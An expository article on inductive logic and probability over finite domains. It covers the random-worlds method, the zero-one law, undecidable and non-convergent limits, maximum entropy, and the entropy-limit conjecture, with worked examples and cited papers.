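*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) calls this approach the random-worlds method. A world with N individuals is a complete interpretation of the language's predicates, relations and names over the numbers 1 to N. All worlds count equally, so for each N, P_N(A | X) is the fraction of the worlds satisfying X in which A is also true. The probability of A given X is the limit of this fraction as N grows. The limit approximates P_N(A | X) when the number of individuals is large but unknown.

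Each finite language in Carnap's sequence has a name for every individual. A random-worlds language may have only a few names or none, and a name can refer to any of the N individuals. So if 30 of 100 individuals are F, "Eric is F" is true for 30% of the individuals "Eric" could refer to.

Suppose a doctor knows that Eric has jaundice and that about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. The probability that Eric has hepatitis is then 0.8. Learning that Eric is a child doesn't change this, because nothing the doctor knows connects age with hepatitis. If the doctor also knows that about 25% of patients have blue eyes, the probability that Eric has both blue eyes and hepatitis is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The doctor doesn't have to assume that the two are independent, because they are nearly independent in the great majority of worlds.

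"About" is needed because exactly 80% would imply that the number of patients with jaundice is a multiple of five. Bacchus and colleagues therefore give each such statement a small tolerance, let N go to infinity, and then let the tolerance go to zero. If the tolerance went to zero first, "about 80%" would again mean exactly 80%.

The method is designed for reasoning from statistics to individuals, not from samples to statistics. It uses the same equal weights as Carnap's c†, which allows no learning from experience.

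### The zero-one law

Without a premise, the method gives a useless answer for most sentences without names. If a language has finitely many predicates and relations but no names or function symbols (such as "the father of x"), then by the zero-one law, the share of worlds in which a first-order sentence is true tends to either 0 or 1 as N grows.

According to *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023), Yuri Glebsky announced the law in 1966 and published a proof with three students in 1969. Ronald Fagin discovered it independently, announced it in 1972 and published a proof in 1976. *Zero-one laws for provability logic* (2021) credits Carnap with an earlier proof for one-place predicates.

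In a world with N people, each person can like any of 2^N sets of people, only one of which is empty. The sentence "everyone likes someone" is therefore true in a share of (1 − 1/2^N)^N of the worlds. "Someone likes everyone" is true in a share of 1 − (1 − 1/2^N)^N, because only one of the 2^N sets contains everyone.

| People (N) | "Everyone likes someone" | "Someone likes everyone" |
|---|---|---|
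| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.853 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 |

Fagin's proof uses extension axioms. For a single relation, an extension axiom says that, for any k people, there is another person who likes and is liked by them in some specified pattern. With k = 1, a pattern specifies whether the other person likes the first, is liked by the first, and likes themselves. A given person fits the pattern with probability 1/8, so all N − 1 others fail to fit it with probability (7/8)^(N−1). There are N choices for the first person, so the axiom is false in at most a fraction N × (7/8)^(N−1) of the worlds. This bound is less than 0.0002 when N is 100, and it approaches 0 as N grows. The same argument works for every k.

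*Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2014) explains the rest of the proof. Apart from the choice of labels, only one countably infinite structure satisfies all the extension axioms, so the axioms determine the truth value of every sentence in the language. If a sentence is true in that structure, it follows from finitely many of the axioms, and its limiting probability is 1. Otherwise its negation follows, and its limiting probability is 0. Fagin had first tried to find a formula for the number of worlds that satisfy each sentence. The paper shows that no program can produce an efficient formula of this kind for every sentence, unless certain counting problems are much easier than computer scientists expect.

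The law gives "something is F" a probability of 1 and "all ravens are black" a probability of 0. *Asymptotic truth-value laws in many-valued logics* (2023) notes that the limits stay the same if each simple statement has any fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1, as long as the statements are independent. Even if each person likes any given person with a probability of only one in a million, "everyone likes someone" still has a limit of 1, because the number of independent chances each person has to like someone grows without bound as the domain grows.

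Weights that make individuals depend on one another can produce limits other than 0 and 1. A Markov logic network, for instance, weights worlds by how often they satisfy certain formulas. *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network* (2026) describes a case in which the probability of every first-order sentence tends to 0, 1/2 or 1, and that of "nothing is P" tends to 1/2.

The zero-one law also fails for languages with names or functions. For example, "Eric is F" has probability 1/2. If a function assigns each person the one person they vote for, the share of worlds in which nobody among N people votes for themselves is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as N grows.

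Conditional probabilities can also take values strictly between 0 and 1. The probability of the premise "exactly one thing is F" tends to 0 as N grows, but the premise is true in some worlds of every size. In half of those worlds the thing that is F is also G, so the probability of "something is both F and G" given the premise is 1/2 for every N. The limit of the conditional probability is therefore 1/2, whereas dividing the separate limits would give 0/0.

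### Premises with no finite model

Some premises are false in every finite world. Suppose the premise is that nothing comes before itself, that if x comes before y and y before z then x comes before z, and that everything comes before something. This describes a strict order with no last element, such as the whole numbers in order of size. If you start with any individual and keep moving to a later one, you can never return to one you have already visited, because it would then come before itself. The premise therefore requires infinitely many individuals, so the ratio is 0/0 at every N.

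In *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, Grove, Halpern and Koller avoid this problem by considering only premises that are "eventually consistent", meaning roughly that they are true in at least one world of every sufficiently large finite size. This also excludes "there are exactly seven individuals". The restriction is harmless when reasoning about a hospital, but it rules out the usual axioms of arithmetic, which are true only in infinite domains.

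Finite domains can distort the answer even when the ratio is defined. Suppose the premise is only that the individuals form a strict order in which, of any two, one comes before the other. Every finite order of this kind has a last element, so "there is a last element" has probability 1 at every N and in the limit. Yet the premise doesn't imply it, since the whole numbers satisfy the premise and have no last element. Counting finite worlds in effect adds the assumption that there are finitely many individuals.

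Some symmetry principles have the same effect even in an infinite domain. One of them, Spectrum Exchangeability, groups together the individuals that are indistinguishable in a state-description. It requires two state-descriptions to be equally probable if their groups have the same sizes. Howarth (2015), in *New Rationality Principles in Pure Inductive Logic*, proves that a sentence gets probability 1 under every function with this symmetry exactly when it is true in all finite structures. "There is no strict order without a last element" is one of these sentences, so the premise about such an order has probability 0. c† has this symmetry, because it makes all state-descriptions of the same individuals equally probable.

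### Limits that don't exist

Even if a premise has finite models of every size, the ratio may not converge. Suppose the premise is that people are paired off, with each person having at most one partner and at most one person left over. Nobody is left over when N is even, and exactly one person is when N is odd, so the probability of "nobody is left over" alternates between 1 and 0 as N grows and has no limit. One could report the whole range from 0 to 1, as Grove and colleagues suggest for cases without a limit, but that range is uninformative.

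There is also no general way to tell whether a limit exists. Grove and colleagues report that if the language has even one two-place relation, nearly every question about these conditional limits is "highly undecidable". A companion paper, *Asymptotic conditional probabilities*, gives the full results.

This can happen when the premise describes a computation. The premise orders the individuals and uses them both as moments in time and as memory cells. Its relations record what each cell contains at each moment, and follow the rules of a particular computer program. A world with N individuals then records the first N moments. Let the query be "the display shows 1 at the last moment". Its probability is either 1 or 0 for each N, so it has a limit only if the display eventually stops changing. No program can decide whether this happens for every computation. Even a program that could tell which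 computations finish couldn't always decide it, because the display may also stop changing in a computation that never finishes.

Compton, Henson and Shelah, in *Nonconvergence, undecidability, and intractability in asymptotic problems*, show that these problems can arise without a premise. If every world has a built-in linear order as well as a two-place relation, some first-order sentences have no limiting probability. For any rational number between 0 and 1, it is undecidable which sentences have a limiting probability within that bound.

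By contrast, a program can decide whether a sentence covered by the zero-one law has a limit of 0 or 1. Grove and colleagues report that if the language has only one-place predicates and names, a program can also decide whether a first-order premise is true in arbitrarily large finite worlds. If it is, the limit conditional on that premise exists and a program can calculate it.

### Counting worlds and maximum entropy

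With one-place predicates, the limit often equals the answer from Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the most evenly spread probabilities that fit the available information. The entropy of a list of shares p1, ..., pk that add up to 1 is

H = −(p1 ln p1 + ... + pk ln pk),

where 0 ln 0 counts as 0. It is highest when all the shares are equal.

Suppose the premise is that at most 30% of individuals are F, and the query is whether an individual named a is F. The number of ways to choose which r of the N individuals are F is N!/(r!(N − r)!). When N is large, this is roughly e^(NH), where H is the entropy of the shares r/N and 1 − r/N, so a small change in entropy changes the number of worlds by a large factor. With 100 individuals, there are about 2.9 × 10^25 ways for 30 of them to be F but only 5.4 × 10^20 ways for 20 of them, about 55,000 times fewer.

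The premise permits any share of Fs from 0 to 30%, and 30% has the highest entropy because it is closest to one half. Worlds with nearly 30% Fs thus outnumber all the others, and the probability that a is F approaches 0.3:

| Individuals (N) | Probability that a is F |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.261 |
| 100 | 0.293 |
| 1,000 | 0.299 |
| Limit | 0.3 |

With k one-place predicates, there are 2^k kinds of individuals. Grove and colleagues prove that a premise in such a language does little more than restrict the share of individuals of each kind. As N grows, nearly all worlds that satisfy the premise have shares close to the permitted ones with the highest entropy. If only one permitted set of shares has the highest entropy and nothing else is known about a, the probability that a is of a given kind is that kind's share.

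The answer of 0.3 still depends on giving every world the same weight. Carnap's c* gives equal weight to every possible *number* of Fs, so under the same premise the share of Fs is spread evenly from 0 to 30% and the limit is 0.15. Treating worlds that differ only in their labels as a single world has the same effect here. This choice does not affect the zero-one law, but it does affect conditional probabilities.

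The probability can also depend on the tolerances. Grove and colleagues give the example of a premise that the share of Fs is either about 30% or about 40%, but is not about 40%. If both uses of "about 40%" have the same tolerance, only 30% remains. But if the first tolerance is slightly wider than the second, the premise also allows shares just outside the second, which have higher entropy than 30%. With 1,000 individuals, there are about 10^27 times as many ways for 400 of them to be F as for 300. The probability that a is F is then about 0.4 instead of 0.3, however small the tolerances are, so it has no limit unless we specify how the tolerances shrink. Grove and colleagues consider this result reasonable, because nobody should act on a probability that changes so much with a tiny change in the data.

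### Why relations break the link

Maximum entropy works with one-place predicates because there are finitely many kinds of individual and the premise only restricts the proportion of each. Relations allow sentences such as "for every y there is an x that likes y", in which one quantifier must stay inside another. Each further level of nesting can express something new, so no fixed list of kinds is enough. Grove and colleagues suspect that maximum entropy has no useful connection with the problem when relations are allowed.

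A simple example shows how far apart the two answers can be. Let the premise be "only adults like anyone", which allows any share of adults from 0 to 100%. If we considered only the shares of adults and non-adults, maximum entropy would give Eric a probability of 1/2 of being an adult. But when we count worlds, each adult can like any of the 2^N possible sets of people, while each non-adult likes nobody. There are therefore 2^N + 1 possibilities for each person, and Eric is an adult in all but one of them:

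P_N(Eric is an adult | only adults like anyone) = 2^N/(2^N + 1).

This is already 0.999 when N is 10. "Everyone is an adult" has probability (2^N/(2^N + 1))^N, which also approaches 1. Learning that only adults like anyone would thus make us practically certain that there are no children. The same effect occurs in Bertrand's box paradox, but there the premise listed the boxes and coins, whereas here the extra cases come from unstated facts about who likes whom.

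One can still maximize entropy in a finite domain by spreading probability over whole worlds instead of kinds of individual. *Maximum Entropy Reasoning via Model Counting in (Description) Logics that Count* (2025) does this for two restricted languages with relations and counting expressions such as "at least three". The calculation stays manageable because the time needed increases only as a power of the number of individuals. But the paper's methods don't provide a limit for an infinite domain.

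### Two definitions for an infinite language

Another approach is to define maximum entropy for a language that already has infinitely many names. Let a1, a2, a3 and so on name all the individuals, as the Gaifman condition assumes. The n-entropy of a probability function P is

H_n(P) = −(the sum of P(w) ln P(w) over all state-descriptions w of the first n individuals).

Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2021), in *Towards the entropy-limit conjecture*, compare two ways to use it:

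- **Entropy limit.** Owen Barnett and Jeff Paris reinterpret the premises as being about only the first n individuals, so that "everything is F" becomes "a1 to an are all F". They then find the function with the highest n-entropy that satisfies these premises, and take the limit of its probabilities as n grows.
- **Maximal entropy.** The philosopher Jon Williamson leaves the premises unchanged and compares functions on the whole infinite language. P has greater entropy than Q if H_n(P) is greater than H_n(Q) for every n from some point on. One then uses the functions that satisfy the premises and have no rival with greater entropy.

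If there are no premises, both definitions give c†. If the premises are certain, the entropy limit gives equal probability to every state-description that satisfies their finite versions, which is the counting rule. Unlike the counting rule, both definitions also work for uncertain premises.

Jon Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, gives the example of a premise that "everything is F" has probability 0.7. For n individuals, one of the 2^n state-descriptions makes them all F. It gets probability 0.7, and the other 2^n − 1 share the remaining 0.3 equally. Of those others, 2^(n−1) − 1 make a1 F, so the probability that a1 is F is

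0.7 + 0.3 × (2^(n−1) − 1)/(2^n − 1).

The probability that a given individual is F is 0.8 in a domain of two individuals and approaches 0.85 as the domain grows. The limiting function is a mixture in which, with probability 0.7, everything is F and, with probability 0.3, an independent toss of a fair coin determines whether each individual is F.

Maximal entropy gives the same answer, because the mixture passes a test that Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2022) introduced in *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic*. Under this test, a function is the only one with maximal entropy if it satisfies the premises and the gap between its n-entropy and the highest n-entropy the premises allow approaches 0 as n grows.

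The law's probability of 0.7 had to come from the premise. Without premises, every sentence without names has probability 0 or 1, as in the zero-one law, and Williamson reports that a broad class of premises leaves these values unchanged. Williamson also leaves learning from samples to statistics. If a statistician infers from a sample that the rate of Fs is between 0.7 and 0.8, the premises should restrict the probability that the next individual is F to that range. Maximizing entropy then gives 0.7, the value in the range closest to 1/2. This answer is definite, whereas Carnap's λ-continuum leaves λ open, but someone still has to choose how confident the statistician should be before stating a range.

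Both definitions avoid one weakness of natural density, its dependence on the order in which we list the individuals. If the premises mention no names, the individuals are interchangeable at every finite stage, so the entropy limit is the same for every ordering. Williamson describes similar results for maximal entropy.

### The entropy-limit conjecture

Williamson conjectured in 2017 that the two definitions agree whenever the entropy limit exists and satisfies the premises. In that case, the limit would be the only function with maximal entropy. A general proof would support the claim that maximizing entropy leads to a single inductive logic, and would let people use whichever definition makes the calculation easier.

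Mathematicians have proved the conjecture for several kinds of premises that are certain. In the table, "some" and "all" each stand for any number of quantifiers of that kind.

| Form of the premise | What is known |
|---|---|
| One-place predicates only | The entropy limit exists and the conjecture holds |
| "For some x ..." | The entropy limit exists and the conjecture holds |
| "For all x ..." | The conjecture holds wherever the entropy limit exists |
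| "For some x and all y ..." | Some premises have no function with maximal entropy |
| "For all x there is some y ..." | Some premises have no entropy limit |

Landes and colleagues added the third row in 2021. They also proved that the conjecture holds for a single premise with a given probability if it holds when the premise is certain and when its negation is certain. Williamson's 2023 survey lists the general conjecture as one of the field's central open questions.

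Maximal entropy has an advantage when the premises have no finite model, because it doesn't reinterpret them for a finite domain. Landes and colleagues report that some premises have a maximal-entropy function but no entropy limit. Other cases without an entropy limit are still unresolved.

### When no function has maximal entropy

Neither definition works for the simple premise "Someone likes everyone". With n people, 2^(n²) − (2^n − 1)^n state-descriptions satisfy it, and the entropy limit starts by giving them equal probability. The probability that a1 likes everyone is then 4/7 for two people, 0.100 for ten and 0.050 for twenty. It falls roughly as 1/n, because each person is equally likely to be the one who likes everyone and there is rarely more than one.

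For any fixed group of people, the chance that it includes someone who likes everyone therefore approaches 0. Landes (2020), in *The Entropy-Limit (Conjecture) for Σ2-Premisses*, proves that all state-descriptions of the group become equally probable in the limit, as if there were no premise. If we extend these probabilities to quantified sentences by the Gaifman condition, "someone likes everyone" gets probability 0, even though it is the premise and should have probability 1. Landes calls this absurd and concludes that the entropy limit isn't properly defined here. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only limits that satisfy the premises.

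Maximal entropy can't produce this contradiction, because the only candidates are functions that satisfy the premise. But for every such function there is another with greater entropy. If a1 is certain to like everyone, n of the n² statements about the first n people are fixed, which lowers the n-entropy by n ln 2, or about 69 when n is 100. If the person who likes everyone has only a 1/2 chance of being among the first hundred, the reduction can be half as large. Roughly speaking, we can always increase the entropy by making it more probable that this person comes later in the list, but the premise requires the person to be somewhere in the list, so there is no best choice.

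We could also take the limit of each sentence's probability separately, including sentences with quantifiers. "Someone likes everyone" would then have probability 1, because it is certain at every finite stage. But "one of a1 to am likes everyone" would have probability 0 for every m. This violates the Gaifman condition in the same way as de Finetti's lottery.
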